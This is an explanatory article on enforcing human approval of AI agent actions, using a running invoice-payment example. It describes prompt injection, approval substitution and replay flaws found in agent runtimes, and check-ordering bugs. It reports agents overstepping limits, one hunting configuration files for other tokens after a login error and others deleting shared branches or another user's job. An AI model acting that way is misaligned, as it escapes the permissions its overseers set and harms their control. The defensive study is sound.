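# Where approval for AI agent actions should be enforced: the agent's runtime, the server, and binding approval to content

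## The path of an agent's action and the places where it can be stopped

An AI agent is a language model running inside a program that lets it take actions such as looking up a record, sending an email, deleting a file or moving money. The model only produces text, some of which takes the form of a *tool call*, a structured request to run a named operation with given arguments. The program around the model, the *agent runtime*, passes the call to a service that can carry it out. A mistaken payment is much harder to undo than a mistaken sentence, so many agents now pause before consequential calls until a person or an automated reviewer agrees. An *approval* is the decision that one proposed action may run. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval.

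To enforce a decision, some component has to hold the call until approval arrives and drop it if approval never does. Several components could do this, and they differ greatly in what they can prevent.

### One payment from start to finish

Suppose a small company uses an agent to handle its bills, and the bookkeeper asks it to deal with invoice 83, for 1,200 euros, from a supplier called Northfield Ltd. The model reads the invoice and writes a tool call to pay Northfield Ltd 1,200 euros for invoice 83. No money has moved yet, because the call is still only text in the runtime's memory. It can be stopped at up to four places.

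1. The agent runtime receives the call from the model. It can show the bookkeeper a prompt and send nothing until the answer comes.
2. The authorization server issues access tokens, the strings a program presents to show that someone has granted it access. If the runtime holds no token that is good for payments, it must get one here, and the server can refuse or can ask the bookkeeper first.
3. A gateway, if the company has installed one, is a separate service through which every consequential call must pass. It can hold the payment while it seeks approval.
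4. The resource server, here the payment service, holds the money and carries out the action. It checks the token and can still refuse.

After that the euros are gone, and the remaining option is to ask Northfield for a refund.

Although the authorization server is on the list, it usually plays no part in an individual payment. In most set-ups, the runtime got its token days or weeks earlier, when the bookkeeper first connected the agent to the payment service, and it presents the same token with each call. The authorization server is involved in paying invoice 83 only if the runtime needs a new token for this payment.

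In OAuth, the standard behind most such tokens, the "client" is the program that presents the token. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a widely used way of connecting agents to tools, follows that usage. The agent's side is the OAuth client, the tool's side is the resource server, and the authorization server interacts with the user where necessary and issues the tokens. So "client side" here means the agent's own program, not the browser in which the bookkeeper reads email, and "server side" means the resource server.

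Real deployments have more parts than the four boxes show. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) lists a user, a host program, one or more clients, servers, authorization servers, and the "downstream" resources behind them, such as databases and internal services. The tool server that accepts the call to pay invoice 83 may be a thin layer in front of a bank. In that case, the bank is effectively the resource server, and the tool server is closer to a gateway, provided the agent has no other way to reach the bank.

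At the other extreme, the whole path can run on one machine. Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol, and a tool server that connects to the runtime locally is meant to take its credentials from the environment it runs in. A payment made this way involves no authorization server. The tool server that checks the call may be a process on the agent's own computer, where the payment credential is also stored, so its check barely counts as server-side enforcement.

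### Identity, permission and approval

People often confuse authentication, authorization, and approval. Authentication establishes who is calling, authorization establishes what that caller may do, and approval settles whether this one action may go ahead now.

Authentication and authorization have had stable definitions for half a century. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines authenticating as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorizing as granting a principal (the accountable party) access to certain information. "Prescript", a now mostly forgotten term in its glossary, comes close to approval. It means a rule that someone must follow before access, which introduces "an opportunity for human judgment about the need for access".

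Token systems deal with the first two matters but not the third. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that publishes guidance on the protocol, the authorization server roughly covers who the caller is and what someone granted it, while the resource server checks whether the token is valid there and whether policy allows the call. If the agent's token allows payments up to 5,000 euros, a payment of 1,200 euros to Northfield passes both checks, but so does a payment of 4,900 euros to an unknown company. Neither check includes the bookkeeper's judgment about invoice 83.

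Approval also does not replace authorization. OpenID's *AuthZEN Working Group* list of specifications includes a profile for approvals under which the policy service makes the final decision just before the action runs. If the company has frozen payments to Northfield since the bookkeeper approved the payment, it should fail.

The IETF's *A Framework for Policy-based Admission Control*, an internet standards document from January 2000, separates the *policy decision point*, where policy decisions are made, from the *policy enforcement point*, where they take effect. A current standard, *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026), specifies the messages between them. The enforcement point sends a subject, an action, a resource and, optionally, context such as the time of day. In the running example, the subject is the agent, the action is "pay" with the amount as a property,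 and the resource is invoice 83. The decision point replies true or false. The enforcement point must block the request if the reply is false, and may still refuse it if the reply is true but includes extra conditions that the enforcement point does not understand.

With approvals, the decision point is often a person. The bookkeeper can press "no" on a phone, but the payment will still go out unless some component waits for the answer and acts on it. Enforcement can be quite separate from the decision. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes one pattern in which a workflow pauses while a separate application shows the reviewer the proposed action. The application then uses its own credentials to report the reviewer's decision to the workflow, which enforces it.

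The party that starts the pause does not always control it. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes a mechanism in which the developer of a tool server decides that a call needs more input from the user. The server sends the question, but the agent's program displays it and returns the reply. If a payment service relied on this for invoice 83, its question to the bookkeeper and the reply would both pass through the program it wanted to check.

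### What the agent can reach

How much that matters depends on whether the agent is *misled* or *compromised*. The model in a misled agent proposes a bad call, perhaps because someone planted instructions in an invoice. The runtime's code still does what its developers wrote, so an approval prompt there can catch the call. In a compromised agent, someone else controls the runtime or the machine under it and can skip the prompt, so it gives no protection.

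A *trust boundary* is the line between the components that a design relies on and the ones it assumes may be hostile. Kodathala and colleagues draw it for the worst case. Their "agent" takes in the model, its context, its tools, the runtime and the host machine. Its reach covers everything the agent can read, write or answer: its own memory, every tool it can invoke, any credential stored on the host, and the chat window in which it talks to its owner. On the trusted side are a gateway on a separate machine and the user's own device. This is a strict assumption, and plenty of everyday trouble involves only a misled model. But it gives a clean test. An approval is not independent of the agent if the agent can

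- read an accepted answer, or compute one without the user;
- answer the question itself;
- shape what the approver sees by some route other than the call's own content, outside a box marked as untrusted;
- spend the answer on a different call, or spend it twice.

The type of device alone does not determine whether approval is independent of the agent. Kodathala and colleagues point out that a passkey stored on the agent's own host gives no such independence, and neither does a one-time-code secret that the agent can read. This is true even though a passkey, a cryptographic login credential, normally counts as strong proof that a person is present.

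*Agents of Chaos*, a two-week study in which testers attacked working agents, describes an agent that asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset. Both confirmations came in the same conversation from the person who had requested the reset, who was not the owner. The agent was careful, but it never got an answer that only the owner could give. The fix is to collect that answer on a channel tied to the owner's identity and outside the agent's reach.

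### Older ideas from operating systems

Designers of shared computers, which run programs belonging to different people, were already writing about these problems in the 1970s, and three of their ideas apply to AI agents almost unchanged.

The first is *complete mediation*, one of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." Suppose the payment tool has a flawless approval step, but the agent also has a command line and a file containing the bank password. The agent can then make a payment without approval. The fix is to remove this second route or to put the check at the resource server, where all the routes meet. Saltzer and Schroeder also warn designers to be sceptical of any scheme that saves effort by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. This warning applies to a *standing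 grant*, an approval that covers later similar actions without a new request.

The term *confused deputy* comes from Hardy's short 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a story Hardy calls nearly true. Tymshare, a company that sold computer time, had a compiler that wrote usage statistics to a file in its own system directory, so the staff gave the compiler permission to write in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

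Hardy argues that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user and itself, and had no way to specify which to use for each file. The staff added a system call for switching between the two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy's remedy was the *capability*, an unforgeable ticket that both identifies an object and permits its use. With capabilities, the user would have given the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of a name. A user without a ticket for the billing file could not have made the compiler write its output there.

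The agent paying invoice 83 is in the same position as Hardy's compiler. It has the bookkeeper's authority to pay, but it takes the payment details from a document that somebody else wrote. If the document gives the wrong bank account and the model copies it, the payment goes to that account under the bookkeeper's authority. If anything, the agent is more exposed than the compiler. The compiler ran only the code its developers gave it, while text can lead a model to make a call that nobody wanted. The fix is to tie the authority to its intended target by replacing the agent's general permission to pay with permission to pay 1,200 euros to Northfield's account on record for invoice 83.

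The third idea is the gap between checking and using. *Security Analysis and Enhancements of Computer Operating Systems* (Abbott, Chin and colleagues, 1976) describes it as the "time-of-check to time-of-use" problem. In its example, a program asks the operating system to transfer data to or from a stretch of memory. The system checks that the memory belongs to the program, then queues the request because the device is busy. While the request waits, the program can still change the stored address, so the system may use a different address from the one it checked. The system can prevent this by making a private copy of the address that the program can't change, then checking and using that copy.

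Bishop and Dilger, in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (1996), made the idea more precise for the case where a name stops pointing to the same object. A Unix program can refer to a file by its path, which the system looks up afresh each time, or by a descriptor, which stays attached to the file itself. Two operations that both use the path can therefore reach different files. An attacker can exploit this only if there is an interval between check and use, and someone untrusted can change what the name refers to during that interval.

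"Invoice 83" is a name in this sense. If the bookkeeper approves "pay invoice 83" and someone then edits the amount in the accounting system, the approval still matches the words but not the payment. The interval is also very long by the standards of 1976. Cloudflare gives typical waits of minutes for a question from a tool server, and of months or years for an approval held in a stored workflow. Designers can't close that interval while a person is deciding, so the solution has to address the other condition, either by fixing the details at the moment of approval or by checking them again just before payment.

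### Digests, signatures and shared keys

Fixing the details usually takes some cryptography, though only three tools of it.

A *hash function* turns any string of bytes into a short value of fixed length, called a digest. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces a 256-bit digest. The same input always gives the same digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs that share one. Changing 1,200 to 1,201 in the input, for example, changes the digest. A digest shows whether content is the same but not who approved it, because anyone, including the agent, can compute one.

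A *digital signature* shows who approved an action. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce a valid signature on a message, and anyone with the public key can check that signature. If the bookkeeper's phone signs the digest of the payment, the payment service can verify the approval, and so can an auditor two years later.

A *shared-key code*, usually an HMAC, takes less computation than a digital signature. Two parties hold the same secret key, and either can compute a short code over a message that the other can verify. Anyone who can check a code can also make one, so if the runtime holds the key to check approvals, a compromised runtime can forge them. An outsider also cannot tell which of the two parties produced a given code. Before *Approve What, Exactly?*, its first author used shared-key receipts in another system, and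 Kodathala and colleagues list the lack of proof to third parties among the issues that system left open.

### Two questions for every design

Kodathala and colleagues reduce their test to two conditions. Compromising the agent must not be enough to produce the approval, and the approval must commit to exactly the action that executes. A "yes" typed into the agent's chat fails the first condition. A one-time code from the bookkeeper's phone can rely on a secret the agent doesn't hold and still fail the second, because its six digits contain nothing about Northfield or 1,200 euros. They also assume complete mediation, meaning that every consequential call passes through the gateway. In a real system this has to be checked, so the first condition needs to be a little wider. For each place where an approval might stop the payment of invoice 83, the questions are therefore whether the agent can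 bypass or produce the approval, and whether the approval names exactly the action that runs.

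## Approval inside the agent's runtime

The most convenient place to stop the payment to Northfield is the agent runtime, the program that is about to send it. The runtime already handles every tool call, so approval only adds waiting as another possible outcome. Most runtimes implement the wait similarly, but they differ in who writes the approval question and who keeps the answer. Those choices lead to several weaknesses.

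### How the pause works

A developer first marks the tools that need approval. In the OpenAI Agents SDK, a library for building agents, the mark is either "always" or a function that inspects each call's arguments. Vercel's *Tool Approvals*, the guide to a similar library called the AI SDK, gives an example close to the case of invoice 83, in which an administrator's payments above 1,000 wait for a person's approval and smaller ones go through without it. Under that rule, the bookkeeper would be asked to approve a payment of 1,200 euros but not one of 900. In both Vercel's library and Microsoft's Agent Framework, an unmarked tool runs as soon as the model calls it.

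According to OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, when the model calls a marked tool, the SDK checks for an existing decision on that call. If there is none, it records a pending approval instead of running the tool. At the end of the turn, it gives the surrounding application a list of pending approvals and the *run state*, which contains everything it needs to resume. The application can save that state to a file or a database and shut down, so the bookkeeper can respond on Monday to a request from Friday.

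Once the application has an answer, it marks the pending item as approved or rejected and passes the state back to the SDK. The payment tool runs if the call was approved. Otherwise, the model receives a message that the call was rejected and can try something else. An approval normally covers only the call with that ID, according to the Python edition of OpenAI's guide. The developer can also choose "always approve", which extends the approval to every later call to the same tool in that run. For a payment tool, that would cover any amount to any payee. The SDK stores this broader approval in the run state, so it still applies after the state is saved and reloaded.

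Nothing in this loop requires a person. The function that records an approval works the same way whoever calls it. One example in OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* prints a line announcing that a call needs approval, then approves it on the next line. This keeps the sample short and is harmless there, but it shows that the pause only gives the developer a chance to ask someone and doesn't ensure that they do.

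### Who writes the question and who keeps the answer

With a library, the developer usually writes the approval question. OpenAI's terminal example prints the agent's name, the tool's name and the raw arguments, then waits for "y" or "n". Microsoft's *Using function tools with human in the loop approvals* makes the calling program responsible for getting the user's input. Its C# example prints only the function's name, although the arguments are in the same object. A bookkeeper using an application built that way would have to approve "pay" without seeing the recipient or the amount.

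Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a finished product with its own approval prompt. For a shell command, the prompt shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself, and options to approve it, reject it, or approve it along with similar commands in future.

The answer then has to wait somewhere until the call runs. In OpenAI's SDK it sits in the run state, wherever the application has put that. In Microsoft's framework the application adds it to the conversation as a new user message. Vercel's usual arrangement for web applications keeps nothing between requests: the browser sends back the whole conversation each time, with the approval in it. (Vercel calls the browser "the client" and the web application "the server". Since that server runs the agent, it is the agent runtime, and its checks still count as client-side in the sense used here.)

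When the conversation comes back, Vercel's library checks that the arguments have the right form and runs the approval policy again. If the company has since added a rule against paying Northfield, the payment fails even though it was approved. By default, though, the library can't verify that the runtime ever requested approval, so an approval that exists only in the returned history can pass. If the developer supplies a secret key, the runtime uses it to sign each approval request, covering the tool's name, the call ID and the arguments, and the library won't run the call without a valid signature. This feature is still labeled "experimental". A valid signature proves that the runtime requested approval for exactly this call but not who answered, and a compromised runtime could still forge one.

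Microsoft's *Human-in-the-Loop with AG-UI*, which covers agents that communicate with their users over a network, shows a similar dependence. After the user answers, the C# sample rebuilds the function call from the name and arguments in the returned messages, without comparing them with a stored original. A developer adapting the sample for payments would need to add that comparison or a signature.

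### Permission rules

Few people would tolerate a prompt for every command, so coding agents let users set rules in advance. Claude Code has three kinds of rule. Deny rules block a call, ask rules force a prompt, and allow rules let the call run without one. Claude Code checks them in that order and applies the first match, even if a later rule is more specific. A rule that denies all commands for a cloud service therefore overrides one that allows a single harmless command for that service.

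Anthropic stresses that the program, not the model, enforces these rules. The rules therefore still hold when the agent is misled, whereas instructions in a prompt only shape what the model tries to do.

When a Claude Code user chooses "yes, and don't ask again" for a shell command, the program saves an allow rule in a settings file, and the rule applies to later sessions anywhere in the same repository. A similar answer about a file edit lasts only until the session ends. Claude Code offers these options only when the prompt can show everything they would allow. If the user approves a chain of commands this way, the program saves a separate rule for each part that needed approval.

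These rules all match the text of a command, which is a weak way to control what the command does. A rule against commands that begin with `git push` does not match the same push with an option placed before `push`. A rule against reading a certain file does not stop a script that opens the file itself. Anthropic says such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". A *sandbox* fixes this by having the operating system limit the command's access to files and the network, however the command is worded.

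People also see fewer of these prompts than they used to. In recent versions of Claude Code, most interactive sessions start in *auto mode*, where a second model, the classifier, takes over most of the reviewing. According to Anthropic, the order is fixed. The user's rules apply first, then most read-only actions and most edits in the working directory go ahead, and the classifier reviews nearly everything else. A software developer may work a whole afternoon without seeing a prompt, even though the approval step is active throughout.

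### What the runtime knows

Unlike payments, many agent actions don't go through a resource server that could refuse them. When a coding agent deletes a folder on a laptop, the operating system carries out the request with the user's own permissions, usually without an access token that could be withheld. The check therefore has to happen in the runtime or in the operating system beneath it. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, uses both. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a sandbox typically confines local work to the current project folder, and an approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask.

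The operating system can enforce a boundary, but it lacks the conversation showing what the user wanted, which the runtime has. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a code repository. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The server received a well-formed command from someone with permission to make it. Only a reviewer who could read the user's request would notice that the user might have meant the branches on their own machine. In another case, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the closest name, which could have belonged to someone else.

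Anthropic came close to testing this argument when it gave its classifier different amounts of context. The final version reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. A version that read only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. A payment service is in roughly the same position, since it receives the calls without the conversation. It can be strict, but it has little basis for distinguishing an unusual payment that the bookkeeper requested from one that the agent initiated on its own. Even with the user's messages, the classifier let through 17 percent of a small set of real overeager actions.

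The runtime also has calls to different services in one place. Suppose the agent reads Northfield's bank details from the accounting system and then posts them on a public forum. The accounting system receives an ordinary read from an authorised user, and the forum receives an ordinary post. Detecting the leak requires looking at both calls together, and neither service has both. Having the calls in one place also helps investigators. OpenAI reports that when its security software raises an alarm about unusual Codex activity, its security team's AI agent checks the Codex logs for the original request, the tool activity and the approval decisions.

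The company that hosts the model also has much of this context, because the conversation passes through its servers. Claude Code can now send an action to Anthropic's server for review in the same traffic that carries the model's requests. This moves the decision point off the user's machine, but the runtime remains the enforcement point and blocks the action if no verdict arrives.

A restriction stated only in conversation can be lost. If a user says "don't push", the classifier treats that as a reason to block, but it has to reread the conversation each time to find the instruction. When the runtime shortens the history of a long session, it may remove the instruction, and the restriction then no longer applies. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any restriction that must hold.

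### An audit of ten runtimes

The vendors' guides describe how the pause should work when nobody interferes with it. In October 2026, Kodathala and colleagues tested what happens when somebody does. They examined ten runtimes: Agno, AutoGen AgentChat, CrewAI, Google ADK, LangGraph, the Model Context Protocol's Python library, the OpenAI Agents SDK, OpenClaw, Pydantic AI and smolagents. They wrote a test program for each and ran nine in isolation, with a stub in place of the language model so that the model's behaviour would not affect the results. OpenClaw needs a real model, so they read its released code instead. Smolagents had no approval mechanism, while CrewAI and AutoGen each had two, which the audit treats separately.

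The binding tests checked who could change a call between its approval and its execution. Edits by the approver did not count against a runtime, because editing the arguments is a legitimate feature. The tests covered anyone who could call the documented function for resuming a run and anyone who could write to the place where the paused run was stored. A mechanism passed if neither could change what ran. It got a partial mark if only someone with write access could, and it failed if someone resuming the run could. Of the eight mechanisms that could be measured, three passed, one got a partial mark and four failed.

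OpenAI's SDK passed because it ties each call ID to one fixed set of arguments and rejects a resumed run whose arguments differ. AutoGen's approval step for running code and the Model Context Protocol library also passed, and Google ADK got a partial mark. LangGraph and Agno run whatever arguments are in the saved state when a run resumes, so approval for 1,200 euros could release 12,000. Pydantic AI takes the arguments from a message history that the caller supplies. In CrewAI, add-on code can alter arguments that earlier add-on code has approved, a gap the audit rates as low severity.

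A failure is more or less serious depending on who can call the resume function. If only the company's own back-end system can call it, an outsider has to break into that system first. Agno makes the function available over a network, so more depends on how the company has secured the connection. The 2026 paper *Loopjacking* reported this substitution in Agno versions up to 3.0.9, and Kodathala and colleagues later found it in 3.0.10 and 3.1.3.

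Five mechanisms also failed to limit an approval to a single use, because they recorded it as spent only within the saved run. If someone restored an earlier copy of the run, perhaps after a crash, and resumed it, the approved call executed a second time. Northfield would then receive 2,400 euros for invoice 83. These approvals lack a one-time number and an expiry date of their own. The fix is to add both and to record the approval's use where a rollback cannot erase it. Only two mechanisms passed, one in CrewAI and one in AutoGen, because they require new approval for every call.

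None of the seven mechanisms in which the audit could measure flooding limited the number of pending requests. In five runtimes, a single model turn produced 20 requests at once, and a tired approver may not read the fifteenth carefully. A cap would fix that. No runtime produced a signed record that an outsider could check, though this finding comes from reading the programming interfaces, not from an experiment. The runtimes store the approval as an unsigned flag in the run state, so an auditor checking whether the bookkeeper approved invoice 83 would have to rely on the company's own files.

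The counts do not include independence from the agent. Approval code inside the agent's process by definition cannot be independent of the agent, so Kodathala and colleagues marked independence as a failure without testing it.

These results describe the default behaviour of particular libraries. The audit includes test procedures for the proprietary coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor, but these were not run. It also did not cover Vercel's library or Microsoft's Agent Framework. A careful integrator could close several of the gaps by displaying the arguments clearly, storing each approval with a one-time number and resuming runs only from a trusted service.

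### The order of checks

A runtime often contains more than one check. A company might install a policy check that refuses forbidden actions outright, alongside a prompt that asks the user about the rest. Whether the policy check does its job then depends on where it sits, as Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Routine Operations Break Architectural Pattern Relationships in LLM Agent Harnesses*, found with OpenCode, another coding agent. ("Harness" is another word for the runtime.)

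The tests used an add-on called Permission Reviewer, which applies a policy just before OpenCode would ask the user. At first it checked every edit. Then the simulated user answered one prompt with "always", and OpenCode saved a rule allowing edits to any file. The policy prohibited the next edit, but it went through without a policy check in all four runs. Permission Reviewer is documented as reviewing calls that still need the user's answer, and the saved rule meant that this edit no longer did, so the check was skipped without any crash. In two comparison runs where the user answered "once", the policy check covered every later edit. Removing the saved rule also restored the check.

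Xia and colleagues then tried checks in other positions while keeping the saved rule in force. OpenCode's own settings also refused one edit outright, and that edit showed how early each check ran.

| Check | Edits checked after "always", per run | Edit refused by OpenCode's settings | When the policy called for a person's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Reviewer as published | 0 of 1 | Not tested | Not tested |
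| Permission Reviewer, changed to include calls already allowed | 6 of 6 | Missed | Asked the user, and also asked about edits that the policy allowed |
| The study's own check, just before the tool runs | 6 of 6 | Checked | Refused the edit, as it had no way to ask |
| ACP, a published add-on that checks before the tool runs | 3 of 3 | Checked | Ran the edit without asking again |
| ACP as modified for the study | 4 of 4 | Checked | Asked the user |

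A check that misses the edit OpenCode's settings refused does no direct damage, because that edit never happens. The miss matters only to a company that wants its policy service to record every attempt. The results in the last column are more of a problem. Two checks that caught every prohibited edit still handled the doubtful ones badly, one by refusing them all and the other by letting them run without a new approval prompt.

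The same fault could affect invoice 83. Suppose the bookkeeper once answered "always" for payments to Northfield, and the company later freezes Northfield's account after a dispute and adds the freeze to its policy. If the policy check examines only payments that would have raised a prompt, the freeze won't stop payments to Northfield, because the check doesn't cover calls that an earlier approval already allows. The fix is to run the policy check on every payment, whatever the bookkeeper has agreed to before.

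The order of add-ons caused a similar problem in DeepSeek Harness, where add-ons receive each call in turn until one of them gives a final answer. The researchers placed the policy add-on ahead of the approval add-on, then switched it from observing to enforcing. The switch removed the policy add-on and put it back at the end of the queue. The approval add-on then asked the operator first and treated the answer as final, so the policy checked none of the next five edits. Both add-ons remained active, and the runtime gave no warning. Moving the approval question to after the whole queue fixed this, and the policy then checked all five edits.

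In the one case the study tried with Claude Code, a policy add-on still blocked a destructive command after the user had saved an allow rule. The add-on uses a *hook*, custom code that Claude Code runs before its permission prompt. A hook can refuse a call outright, but Anthropic notes that a hook's "allow" does not skip the deny and ask rules.

Xia and colleagues chose their cases to expose such faults, so the results show that the faults occur in released software but not how common they are. The OpenCode findings rest mainly on two policy add-ons, and the DeepSeek Harness versions were developer previews. A company can look for the same fault in its own set-up by matching every executed action to a policy decision. Checking only whether the add-ons were switched on would have missed the fault in both runtimes.

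### Beyond the runtime's reach

Even a well-ordered set of checks covers only the calls that the runtime carries out. Vercel's approvals do not apply to tools that the model's provider runs on its own machines, and they are not available for the tools of a subagent (a helper agent that the main agent starts). In OpenAI's SDK, approvals do cover nested agents, but some automatic checks run only for the first or last agent in a chain. OpenAI therefore advises developers to put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect.

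Users can also switch the prompts off. Claude Code has a mode that skips nearly all of them, although deny rules still apply, and Anthropic recommends it only for isolated environments. Codex has an approval policy called `never`, and OpenAI describes a "full access" setting that combines this policy with no sandbox. Users can also add a type of extension that Anthropic calls a "mod", which can approve a call that a deny rule refuses if the machine has neither central management nor a business login. Administrators can lock many of these choices through centrally managed settings, which helps against an impatient employee but much less against someone who controls the machine.

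The access token is harder to control from inside the runtime, because it works for any program that presents it. In one of the incidents that led Anthropic to build auto mode, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other tokens it could use. If the bookkeeper's payment token were in such a file, a script, a second agent or a thief with a copy could use it to pay Northfield, or anyone else, without triggering the runtime's prompt. The runtime can make this less likely by keeping the token out of files that the agent can read. But the payment service receives the same token in every case, so without its own check, it cannot distinguish a payment that the bookkeeper approved from one that nobody approved.

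## Approval at the service that carries out the action, or at a gateway in front of it

The payment service needs its own check to tell an approved payment from an unapproved one. This check covers every program that presents the token. However, most services answer a request within seconds, with a result or an error, while the bookkeeper may not respond until Monday. The service therefore needs a way to reply that the payment can't go ahead yet but could if someone approves it.

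### A refusal that approval can change

*AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) specifies that reply in detail. It extends the Authorization API, which answers true or false. Under the profile, a "false" answer can include an offer to request approval, a combination called a *requestable denial*. McGuinness sums this up as "deny, but escalate" in *Authorization denied is no longer enough*.

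An error alone doesn't show an agent how to proceed. Nick Davis of the identity company Okta, quoted in an announcement by the OpenID Foundation (2026), says that an agent hitting a policy boundary today "works around it in increasingly complex ways". The agent that searched configuration files for other tokens after a login error did much the same.

Suppose the payment service is the enforcement point for invoice 83. The exchange then runs like this:

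1. The agent calls the payment tool with its ordinary token. Before doing anything else, the payment service asks its decision point whether this payment may run.
2. The decision point answers false and attaches the offer to request approval.
3. The payment service sends an access request to the approval service, repeating the details of the refused payment.
4. The approval service opens a task, marks it "pending" and returns an identifier for it. The bookkeeper or a manager gets the question through whatever system the company uses.
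5. The payment service checks the task from time to time, or waits for a notification.
6. After the approval, the payment service asks the decision point again, with the approval attached. The money moves only if the answer is now true.

The refusal would look roughly like this, with values made up for invoice 83:

```json
{
  "decision": false,
  "context": {
    "evaluation_id": "eval_0083",
    "reason": "approval_required",
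    "access_request": {
      "template": "payment_approval",
      "expires_at": "2026-12-07T10:25:00Z",
      "binding_token": "(signed value)"
    }
  }
}
```

The binding token links the access request to the payment that the decision point refused. The payment service returns the token unchanged, and the approval service rejects the request if the details don't match. An evaluation identifier that the approval service can look up serves the same purpose. If the decision point can supply neither, the profile forbids it from offering approval.

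In the profile's example, the offer to request approval lasts ten minutes, the task can stay open for nearly three hours after the refusal, and the approval is valid for four hours once given. The ten-minute limit applies only to the software that has to open the task, so the approver can take longer than that to respond.

The last evaluation matters most because approval alone does not permit the action. The decision point treats the approval as a fact about the request, like a person's role, and applies the policy in force at that moment. It must also check whether anyone has revoked the approval. In a blog post about the same design, McGuinness describes an agent approved to read a company's quarterly financials. If the user leaves the finance system before the agent reads them, the decision point can deny the request when it evaluates it again.

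### What the profile leaves to the payment service

The profile always ties an approval to the subject, the resource and the action, but it covers only those parts of the context that the decision point has listed in a protected form. A designer therefore has to be careful where to put a payment amount. An approval for 1,200 euros covers that amount if it is a property of the action "pay", but if the amount is an unlisted item in the context, the approval would also fit a payment of 12,000 euros. The same applies to the agent's identity, which McGuinness's blog example puts in the context, with the user as the subject.

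By default, an approval under McGuinness's profile covers any later request with the same subject, resource, action and relevant context until it expires. This suits access to a document, which a person may open repeatedly, but a second identical payment of invoice 83 within the four hours would match the same approval. The payment service can prevent the second payment by recording the invoice as paid, or the approval as used, in the same operation that sends the money. The profile's key for spotting repeated submissions stops duplicate requests for approval, not duplicate payments.

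The profile also doesn't specify what the approver sees or require the enforcement point to be on the server side. An agent runtime could send the same messages, but a compromised runtime could skip them, as it can skip any other prompt. A company buying a product that "supports AuthZEN approvals" therefore still has to ask which component blocks an unapproved payment.

### The proposed change to the Model Context Protocol

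SEP-2848, "Asynchronous Approval for Tool Calls", proposes bringing this exchange to tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol. According to McGuinness, the tool server would act as the enforcement point and handle the access request itself. The agent would make an ordinary call to pay invoice 83 and get back a task identifier with the status "working". It would then check the task periodically until the server returned the result. The agent would never receive a new access token or the approval itself, so it would have no approval to use on another call.

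*Tasks Extension* (Chang and McCaffrey, 2026) already defines the task mechanism for any slow tool call, such as a large computation. The server decides for each call whether to return a task, but it can return one only to an agent program that has declared support for tasks. If a call can't run any other way, a program without that support gets an error, so an older agent could not use this form of approval. The specification advises agent programs to save task identifiers to durable storage so that they can resume after a crash.

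Chang and McCaffrey point out that some servers can't tie a task to a particular caller, so anyone with the task's identifier can retrieve or cancel it. A payment service can usually tie the task to an account, and should. Under SEP-2848, a stranger with the identifier still couldn't approve the payment, because the approver answers the approval service directly rather than through the task.

These pieces are at different stages:

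| Piece | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization API 1.0 | Carries the question and the true-or-false answer | Final specification since January 2026 |
| Access Request and Approval Profile | Adds the requestable denial, the pending task and the second evaluation | Working group draft, announced in June 2026 |
| AuthZEN profile for tool calls | Translates a tool call's arguments into an AuthZEN question | Working group draft, announced in June 2026 |
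| Tasks Extension | Lets a tool server return a task in place of a result | Final |
| SEP-2848 | Connects the approval profile to tasks | Neither accepted nor final |

The first date comes from the OpenID Foundation, which announced both drafts together. *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026), the profile for tool calls, would provide a standard way to turn "pay 1,200 euros to Northfield" into a subject, an action and a resource. McGuinness calls SEP-2848 a draft and experimental, and it is missing from the Model Context Protocol's index of accepted and final proposals, whose newest entry dates from October 2026. So a company can build on a finished standard for the question and its answer, but the approval exchange could still change.

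### Drafts, delays and second signatures

Services can hold an action for approval without any of these protocols. The simplest way is to split the action into two operations, creating a draft and sending it. The agent's credential lets it create a draft payment but not send it. The bookkeeper opens the payment service, finds the draft to Northfield and releases it. Email works the same way if the agent may write drafts but not send them. The split fails if the agent can also call the send operation, or if it can edit a draft while the bookkeeper is reading it. The service should therefore lock the draft when the bookkeeper opens it, or reject the release if the draft has changed since then.

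Some services return a link for each action instead. Base's *Approval Mode* documents a tool server for cryptocurrency transactions in which every write call returns a web address and a request identifier. The user opens the address and approves the transaction in their own account, while the agent uses the identifier to check for the outcome. A tutorial from WorkOS, which sells login software, divides the work similarly. The approver logs in and decides in a browser, and the agent only passes an identifier back and forth.

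For deletions, the service can hide the records immediately but wait, say, 30 days before destroying them, so that anyone with the right authority can restore them in the meantime. The agent doesn't have to wait for someone to answer a prompt. The delay only helps if the agent can't use its credential to shorten it or to purge the hidden records, and if the backups aren't deleted along with the originals. This method can't undo an email that has been sent or a payment that has reached a stranger's bank.

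Many companies already require two people for large payments, one to enter the payment and another to release it. Saltzer and Schroeder listed this idea among their design principles in 1975, under the name "separation of privilege". If an agent acts with the bookkeeper's authority, the two are one party, so the bookkeeper's approval doesn't count as a second party's. A company that wants two human decisions has to tell the payment service whose authority the agent is using, and the service has to refuse to let that person release the payment.

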